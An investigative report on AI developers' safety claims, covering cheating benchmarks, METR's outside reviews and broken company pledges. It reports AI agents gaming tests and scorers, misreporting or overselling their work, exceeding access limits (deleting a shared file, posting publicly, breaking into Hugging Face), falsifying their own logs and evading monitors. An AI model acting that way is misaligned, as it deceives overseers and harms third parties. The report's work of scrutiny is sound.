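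According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent counted as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, reached its goal in a way that defeated the purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one case, an agent supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

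| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

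Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cheated in between 16.6% and 44.1% of runs.

Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated 4% of the time in all of them. The small differences may also be due to chance, but the gap between 4% and 50% can't be. For Opus 5.5, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%.

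In July Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date, based on its own audit. Yet in Gray Swan's test, Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, and far more often than OpenAI's best models. Anthropic's claim can still be true, because its audit averages many kinds of behavior and the comparison was with earlier Claude models. But a customer who took "most aligned" to mean that Opus 5 wouldn't cut corners would have been disappointed.

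The blogger peralice had found that Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5 on a different benchmark, while Gray Swan measured no difference between them. So whether Anthropic's newest model cheats less seems to depend on the scenarios.

According to *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra at its September launch as having overtaken Anthropic's model, but acknowledged that Astra sometimes tries to evade oversight. Gray Swan's 0.8% is a good result, but it is for a later version and comes from scenarios that cover ordinary tasks, so it doesn't show that OpenAI has fixed this problem.

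The most useful finding about Google DeepMind's models is how much they differ. One cheats nearly eight times as often as another. Leike may be right that Google's models improved in late 2025, along with OpenAI's, as he wrote in January, but a customer can learn little about the model they are about to use from a remark about a company's models in general.

### Who pays Gray Swan

Gray Swan says that it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it also sells private tests to AI developers, which gives it a reason not to annoy them. A Gray Swan sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers developers "findings rigorous enough to cite in your model card."

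Gray Swan also has a more specific tie to OpenAI, whose models took the top four places in the cheating test. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. OpenAI mentioned his role at Gray Swan when it announced his appointment to its board. Nothing suggests that the tie affected the scores, but it is relevant to how independent the ranking is.

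Some other results are evidence against favoritism. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to prompt injection. An Nvidia model did worst on that test, with a 94.3% chance of being compromised within 15 attacks, even though Nvidia is working with Gray Swan on 12 more benchmarks.

Outsiders can download Gray Swan's results but can't rerun the tests, because Gray Swan keeps the test items private, as Anthropic does with its audit scenarios. Readers have to trust the tester in both cases, but Gray Swan has the advantage that it didn't build the models.

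### Cheating that spoils other measurements

AISI, the UK government's testing institute, looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests and published the results in July. It defined cheating as any action that went outside a task's scope or that the rules explicitly prohibited, and it never prompted the models to cheat. An AI monitor read the full record of each attempt. Because the monitor can miss cheating, AISI treats the rates it found as minimums.

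All the models AISI tested cheated at least some of the time. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) puts the rate at 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. When AISI questioned the models afterward, they often failed to admit they had cheated, and they called it wrong less than half the time. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, Sol would raise concerns about a prohibited action and then take it anyway, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the cheating.

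These rates are much higher than the best ones in Gray Swan's table. The newer models may be better, but hacking tests also reward a model for getting past barriers, so they encourage cheating more than office work does. Comparing the two sets of numbers doesn't show how much of the difference is progress.

METR had seen the same behavior a month earlier, when it tested Sol before release. Forkast reports that METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated. The cheating was so frequent that it made METR's estimate of the model's abilities unreliable.

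Suppose a model gets the right answer by exploiting a bug in the test. If the tester counts this as a success, the score will partly measure how good the model is at finding bugs. If the tester counts it as a failure, the score may be too low, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. This choice can decide the result when there are many such cases.

For *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode, where Kouremetis works, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. Telling them not to cheat, listing the forbidden actions and threatening automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Even then, eight models passed some tasks by cheating, and in four models a warning made cheating more common. Dreadnode has an interest in alarming potential customers, but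 its staff checked all 1,518 attempts individually.

Kouremetis also criticizes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reported nearly perfect scores on a hacking benchmark called Cybench without reporting any check for cheating. Inflated scores on such a benchmark make a model look more dangerous than it is, so Anthropic gained no reassurance from them. But a developer that doesn't check its ability tests for cheating also misses evidence about alignment that it already has.

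Attempts to game a test don't always improve the score. In one of Apollo Research's tests, Sol was completely wrong in about 70% of the samples where it tried to work out what the researchers were measuring, according to Forkast. A model that guesses wrong may choose a strategy that makes it look worse or has no effect.

### Work that looks finished

All these tests need someone who can tell when a model has cheated. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt argued that the worst problems are in work where cheating is hard to detect.

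Greenblatt had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, often on large projects that ran unsupervised for a long time. The models frequently oversold their work, played down problems, or stopped early and claimed to have finished. On very difficult tasks, they also cheated fairly often without making this clear. In one small research project, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published paper and run some further tests. Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its report. But when a user asks directly whether the model has followed all the instructions, it typically admits at once that it hasn't.

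Asking a second copy of the model to review the work helps only partly. Greenblatt found that the write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that the model had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewers were told to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs with cheating could accomplish less than honest runs and still get better reviews. This is also a problem for Anthropic's audit because it relies on Claude models to judge Claude's transcripts.

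Greenblatt suggests that training rewarded the models for appearing to succeed, because graders couldn't always distinguish apparent success from real success on tasks that are hard to check. Greenblatt doesn't think the models are pursuing hidden goals or sabotaging the work. Greenblatt hadn't seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie, but would call a human colleague who behaved as they did "pathologically dishonest."

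Anthropic's system cards had described both models as very well aligned, and Greenblatt suggests several reasons for the mismatch. Greenblatt's use of the models may be unusual, or Anthropic may have fitted them too closely to its own metrics and to the way its staff work. Greenblatt doubts that these reasons explain everything and thinks that commercial pressure to understate problems, or some other bias, may account for the rest.

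The first reason could produce a large gap without any dishonesty by the developer. Suppose a model misreports its work on 10% of tasks that are easy to check and 40% of tasks that are hard to check. If 95% of a developer's test tasks are easy to check, the developer will measure a rate of 11.5%. A researcher who uses the same model for work in which 80% of tasks are hard to check will see a rate of 34%, about three times as high. These numbers are invented, but developers do have a strong reason to test models on tasks they can grade.

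Redwood Research acknowledges that many people at AI companies disagree with Greenblatt and consider current models well aligned. Some of Greenblatt's examples could also be failures of ability, since a model that loses track of a long list of instructions may not know that it has skipped one. The examples come from one person's experience, and Greenblatt didn't count how often the problem occurred. But Greenblatt writes that others commonly had the same impression after reading the system cards, and METR's and AISI's results make it more plausible that models would hide shortcuts in ordinary work.

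Greenblatt also gave a 70% chance that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year and a 45% chance that they would be almost completely gone, assuming tasks about as hard for the models available then. Greenblatt expects similar problems to persist on work where even experts disagree about what is good. If so, developers' scores will improve faster than users' experience with the models on that kind of work.

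### Reports from users

Other users have complained about similar behavior. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier labeled 43% of them as overeagerness, meaning the agent did more than the user wanted, and 17% as destructive actions. It rated most reports as harmless or minor, but 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm.

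Nobody has verified these reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a session without problems. The number of successful sessions is also unknown, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often failures happen. It does show what kinds of failure people run into, some of which a developer's tests may miss.

METR's catalog, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has better evidence on fewer cases. In 25 of them an agent overstepped its instructions and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

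Independent reports can also help to estimate how much a developer has missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. Suppose a developer has published 20 kinds of misbehavior in a model, and outsiders searching independently find 10, of which 4 are on the developer's list. The developer's list covers 40% of what the outsiders found. If it also covers 40% of all the kinds that exist, there are about 50 in total, and both sides have missed about 24. Both sides tend to find the obvious problems first, which increases the overlap and makes this estimate too low.

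### The failures that OpenAI's tests missed

Developers learn of some failures only when their own staff start using a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, reports that OpenAI tested an internal model before giving some staff access, but the tests missed several problems. The model was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture about two months before the report.

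In one case, the model was working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its users had told it to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but the competition's rules called for public posting. The model got past the restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up, and posted the results on a public website. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and disguised its actions from a security check that had blocked it. It told the user openly that it was doing this.

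OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of single actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and it judged the rest to be minor. One of the cases it judged minor was an unjustified attempt to get into other employees' computers. OpenAI then restored limited access.

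The account undermines the assumption behind every system card that a model which passes the tests before release will behave much the same afterward, although it doesn't contradict any particular score OpenAI had published. Anthropic had learned to doubt the same assumption from its internal use of Mythos Preview.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the cases, particularly the private ones, since the competition entry was already visible. Other entrants had started to copy its method before OpenAI took the entry down. OpenAI presents the episode as support for releasing models gradually and learning from what goes wrong. Gradual release did limit the damage, but the same facts could equally support longer testing before anyone uses the model.

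### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved. They had been taking a cybersecurity test and were supposed to be isolated from the internet. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI, and their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days. OpenAI states in its technical report that the agents gained administrator-level access and downloaded four private collections of code.

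The attack on Hugging Face makes one of OpenAI's statements look bad. On July 20, the day before it confirmed its involvement, OpenAI wrote in a post that it had "not observed any serious circumvention of safeguards" since restoring access to its long-running model. By then the attack was a week old. According to the technical report, OpenAI had noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face on the 20th.

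The statement may have been literally true, because it concerned a model in internal use and the attack came from agents in a test environment. Whoever wrote it may not have known about the attack. But most readers would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had its agents under control.

A company can also sincerely say it has "observed" no serious problem when some of its employees have seen one. OpenAI discloses in the technical report that an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet as early as late May. In late June, on-call staff linked such activity to the same cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't understand what was happening.

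METR's June test of Sol was a useful warning, because some of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6, the model family in which METR had found a lot of cheating. But the main attacker was an internal model that OpenAI had never released, so a public test of Sol could not have measured that model's behavior.

OpenAI's disclosure that it was the source of the break-in hurt the company, and that counts in its favor. It would count for more if nobody else could have found the source, but Hugging Face had already made the break-in public and had every reason to look for the culprit. The attack should reduce trust in OpenAI's tests more than the disclosure raises trust in its honesty, because the isolation failed and agents that share tricks for fooling a scorer make the scores meaningless.

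### Claude on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic reported more incidents, following the break-ins it had disclosed in July. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

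*Fortune* reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable."

When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, it called the model its safest yet, based on its automated alignment tests. That claim was about average behavior, so a single false tip doesn't refute it, especially given how many users the model has had. But the tip does show that a good average gives little assurance about any particular action.

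In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, Anthropic blamed the break-ins on a faulty test setup. The October report is harder to reconcile with that explanation. A faulty setup can explain why a model had access to the real internet, but not why it worked around restrictions, and some of the new cases came from internal use.

Anthropic deserves more credit for candor here than OpenAI does for the Hugging Face disclosure. The police would probably never have traced a tip in their spam folder to an AI company, so Anthropic could have kept quiet with little risk. But the two-month delay lowers confidence in its monitoring and in any incident count based on that monitoring.

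Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects the public but makes the tests less like real use, where Claude often has internet access. Unless Anthropic can simulate the internet convincingly, its models will have one more clue that they are being tested.

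## Reviews by outsiders with inside access

Outsiders need a company's permission to examine its unreleased models, such as the one that led the attack on Hugging Face, or to study how it trains and monitors its models. METR, the nonprofit that caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, has obtained that permission several times since 2025 and published what it found.

Much of this work is external review, in which a developer writes the case that its models are safe and an outside body critiques it. METR has also gathered evidence and written assessments of its own. Careful reading can reveal inconsistencies in a developer's case, but reviewers need to gather their own evidence to find out whether its factual claims are true.

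### The first review

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) critiques Bowman and colleagues' practice report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic judged the sabotage risk very low mainly because it believed Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

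METR spent about two months on the review. It read the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic staff, and samples of data from the alignment tests. It also questioned employees in writing and on calls. It then graded 16 claims, agreeing with 14 and mostly agreeing with the other two.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would have to reason in writing to deceive anyone on a complex task, and that staff would notice. METR thought that a model might conceal bad motives by something like instinct, especially if training had discouraged it from mentioning them, and that it might recognize tests the same way. That would make the alignment tests less reassuring than Anthropic claimed. METR still considered serious hidden misalignment unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4 and accepted the overall verdict.

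The most valuable result came from METR's routine request that Anthropic confirm a checklist of facts outsiders normally have to assume, including whether training had put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer may well have been an honest mistake, but no reader of the published report could have caught it.

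METR's other checks were more limited. It wanted to interview Anthropic employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, to find out whether their accounts matched, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the company had scaled up training between models, and it couldn't publish the checklist answers.

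An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version lists three significant problems and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic revised its report or answered METR's questions. This improved the report, but someone who reads only the final review will think Anthropic's original case was stronger than it was. In 2026 METR published the original and updated versions of its reviews and recommended that people read the original.

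### Agreement with doubts

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again claimed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR saw the five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, read another draft internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It could also draw on its own tests of the model.

METR agreed with the verdict. Of the 15 claims it graded, it agreed with ten, mostly agreed with four, and was uncertain about one. But it found significant problems in the reasoning behind seven of the 15, so its agreement was weaker than it might first appear.

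METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's alignment assessment. Much of the reassurance from the assessment depends on this claim. METR knew of some mild misbehavior that the assessment had missed, and thought there might be more. In its own tests, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, though it had tested the two models slightly differently. It also expected models to recognize Anthropic's staged scenarios as artificial, and considered the results not very informative until somebody measured how recognizing this affected the models' behavior. Anthropic had also never specified how much or what kind of misbehavior would count as evidence of dangerous goals.

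METR's second major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had originally said this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

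The five may have misunderstood the question. METR didn't know how Anthropic had handled the follow-up, but worried that Anthropic had pressured them. Even without pressure, questioning only the people who said yes biases the count. Suppose each of the 16 has a 30% chance of changing their answer if asked again. Asking only the five who said yes would reduce the number of yeses to 3.5 on average, but asking everyone would raise it to 6.8.

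Anthropic's private answers resolved some of METR's concerns and raised others. For example, Anthropic disclosed that an experiment on secret sabotage had methodological flaws and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at it than the published score suggested. METR became slightly less worried about the model's abilities but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected errors.

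METR qualified its agreement by saying it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic demonstration of new abilities. Those weeks are stronger evidence against some dangers than others. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw. If such a flaw would cause a visible incident within weeks 80% of the time, weeks without one should lower the reader's estimate to about 2%. If it would do so only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 8%. A model that hides its goals and waits for a better opportunity is closer to the second case, and a sabotage report is mainly about that kind of model.

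Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic's central argument assumed misalignment would come mainly from reinforcement learning, when earlier stages of training could also cause it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but didn't use it. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

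### The right answer for the wrong reasons

METR's May review assessed a different risk, that a model might contribute to a catastrophe by automating research and development in some field. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had called this risk very low for Opus 4.6 and all its less capable models. METR again saw non-public material, and this time judged the published evidence inadequate.

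Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the framing and answer options were poor, and that its own earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. It also found that Anthropic had counted one person's blank answer as a "no." The broader argument had a gap too, because AI could speed up AI research to a dangerous degree long before it automated the whole job.

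METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. METR also wrote an updated review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

In both March and May, some of METR's confidence came from evidence that didn't exist when Anthropic released the model. METR's agreement is therefore a good reason to believe that Opus 4.6 turned out not to be catastrophically dangerous, but a weaker reason to trust how Anthropic decided to release it. A company that reaches the right verdict on poor evidence may reach the wrong one with a more capable model.

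### METR's own assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out the same month. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it very hard to shut down.

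In March METR could only object that staged tests of misalignment were weak, but in its own assessment it could choose what evidence to look for. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it used four of its own benchmarks and two others, set eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure, and studied incidents that companies had reported to it privately. It put little weight on staged tests, which make up much of Anthropic's public evidence.

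It also covered whole companies, including models they hadn't released. This is a big advantage over reviewing one model at launch, since a model can do harm inside a company without reaching the public.

Access also let outsiders test the companies' defenses. A METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic for several weeks disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort, though METR believes this would be very hard for current models. In 2026, outside testers also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring (Rein and Kaufman, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). OpenAI reported fixes, but METR had not verified them, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

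None of the four companies could approve or veto the Frontier Risk Report, which was an improvement on the March review. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only small edits in response. But each company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information. The companies could also redact or anonymize that information, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions.

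Companies' right to leave silently is the more serious weakness. Suppose six companies join an assessment and the assessor finds serious problems at two of them. If those two leave, the public reads only about the other four and never learns of the problems. Nothing suggests that any company left METR's assessment, but under these terms the public might not have found out if one had.

METR also admits that its need for good working relationships with companies influenced the design of the assessment and some of its judgment calls. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions. One reader commented that the evaluator depends more on the relationship than the company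 does on the evaluation.

This admission counts in METR's favor. A criticism that METR publishes despite these pressures deserves a lot of weight, but the absence of one deserves less, because METR may have had a criticism and decided it wasn't worth the trouble. METR also has reasons to speak well of its own work. In the progress report, written for its supporters, it calls the Frontier Risk Report the "most rigorous independent assessment" of catastrophic AI risks to date and mentions none of these compromises.

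### Six days at OpenAI

In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, METR said that investigators of such incidents should ask whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had caused the behavior, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. The investigation OpenAI agreed to on July 29 gave METR and Redwood Research six days on OpenAI's premises, up from the two originally planned.

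OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between June 26 and July 13, and nearly all the records that Wijk and colleagues reviewed came from July 7 or later. This left out the agents' earlier message boards and their further break-ins into OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

The investigators could answer seven questions. Six asked which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the cybersecurity test had contributed to the misbehavior. It had, because an estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. How the behavior had arisen in training was out of scope, so the public learned much less about the role of OpenAI's training in the attack than about the role of the faulty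 test. The investigators also couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, its plans to prevent another break-in, or the full extent of this one.

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on OpenAI's unreleased model, and the investigators couldn't use it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because it had shut the model down and encrypted it after the attack. The investigators could therefore read what the agents had done but couldn't test whether the model would behave differently in other circumstances.

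The investigators also had far too much to read. There were about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the attackers. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. For example, one attacker had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators never caught Sol lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

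METR didn't take payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for this analysis. By the last visit, OpenAI had also raised the limit on how much text the analysis agents could process per minute tenfold. Without that help, the investigators couldn't have covered so much material in six days.

The two return visits greatly improved the investigation. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR asked for a broader set to tell what was missing, but offered to publish without it if the report described the gap. OpenAI at first chose publication without the broader set because collecting the data would take too long. On the second visit, the investigators traced a sample of the agents' messages and found that most of those about the attack came from agents whose transcripts they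 didn't have. OpenAI checked and put the share they did have at roughly 30%. It then invited them back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, including some they had already seen. The final collection covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. At least 96 transcripts contained fake results or commands that differed from those the agent had run. The examples they found were small tests, but the discovery matters a good deal to anyone who relies on such records, and a report written after the first or second visit would have missed it. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back. The investigators probably helped by stating publicly how much was missing.

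OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public report to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also edited the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They acknowledge that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

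OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls this work a "third-party assessment" and the resulting report "independent." The investigators also used "independent" in their report's title. Some readers objected that an investigation can't be independent when the company under investigation controls the scope, can redact the report and decides whether to invite the investigators again. Others pointed out that OpenAI had brought the team back twice when its data proved inadequate.

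The critics are right about the terms, though the investigators reached their own conclusions and didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out. "Outside investigation" would have been more accurate. The findings are strong evidence of what the agents did between July 7 and July 13, but they give little reason to believe OpenAI has fixed the cause.

### More access, more redactions

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun with a team from METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff now have company computers, desks, and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限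 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the METR team's risk analysis.

The older arrangement was much more restrictive. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the August report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could veto the review. Anthropic didn't redact anything, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check.

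Better access doesn't satisfy every critic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that METR shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

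The comparison with banks makes the arrangement look more independent than it is, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR doesn't take payment for its assessments, but it can't do them without access that only the companies can grant. Still, a reviewer that only wanted to please Anthropic probably wouldn't have published the May review.

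METR published the first results from the closer arrangement on November 5. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, and withholding the information may even be good for safety. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

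In 2025, METR found Anthropic's redactions fairly small. METR now sees more, including more that it can't publish, so readers have to rely more on its judgment. That is still better than relying on Anthropic's judgment, because METR gains less from a reassuring answer. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check whether METR chose the right one.

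The same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but disagreed about the company's early warning threshold, which it thought the models had plausibly already crossed. Without METR's access, the public would have had only Anthropic's account of this question, and Anthropic also decides how much of the evidence the public can see.

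## Promises kept and broken, and what staff have said

Readers without METR's access can still check whether a developer did what it promised. A promise has a date and wording that people can eventually compare with what happened. A developer that keeps its promises even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage earns some trust for the statements nobody can check.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." Compute is the computing power needed to train models and experiment on them. Kahn (2024) reported the following May, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team had never received anything close to that. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. According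 to Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* later put the team's share at around 1–2%.

OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. It might have pointed to the promise's wording in its defense, because one source said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% at first and most of it in the fourth year, in which case the team's share was on schedule. But OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months and reassigned its roughly 25 members, so it is hard to believe that it was going to provide most of the 20% in the fourth year. Kahn's sources were anonymous and disagreed about when the trouble started, but they all agreed on the main point, and it is fair to call this a broken promise.

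The pledge covers only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The company has far more now, so it could still deliver the promised amount by July 2027 using a modest share of its total. But unless it publishes how it uses its computing power, nobody outside the company would know whether it had kept the pledge.

### Google's late model card

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. One was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases," including the results of safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and offered it free to everyone in its Gemini app within a week. It published a short model card for the model on April 16.

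In August 2025, *TIME* reported that 60 British lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking safety commitments it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was honoring them.

The White House commitment sets no deadline, so a report published three weeks after release arguably satisfies its wording. The delay is less serious than never publishing, but it defeats much of the purpose, because people had no safety results to consult when they started using the model. Google said the release was experimental, which is a weak excuse for a product that anyone could use.

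### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

In September 2023, according to PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that its new Responsible Scaling Policy implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. The company removed this commitment when it rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026. It still promises to keep its existing safeguards whatever its competitors do, but it now presents most of the stronger ones as recommendations for the whole industry.

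Anthropic explained the change the same day, saying that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had done little, and that a company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

The old commitment was weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards because of what others were doing. At first the footnote applied only in an "extreme emergency," but the second version, from October 2024, extended it to cases where any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the commitment was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not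 correcting them.

Anthropic revised its policy openly, which is different from breaking a promise. It announced the change and gave reasons before it had to pause. Even so, the revision is some evidence about how far Anthropic's next promise can be trusted. OpenAI, by contrast, seems never to have told the public that it was giving up on the 20%.

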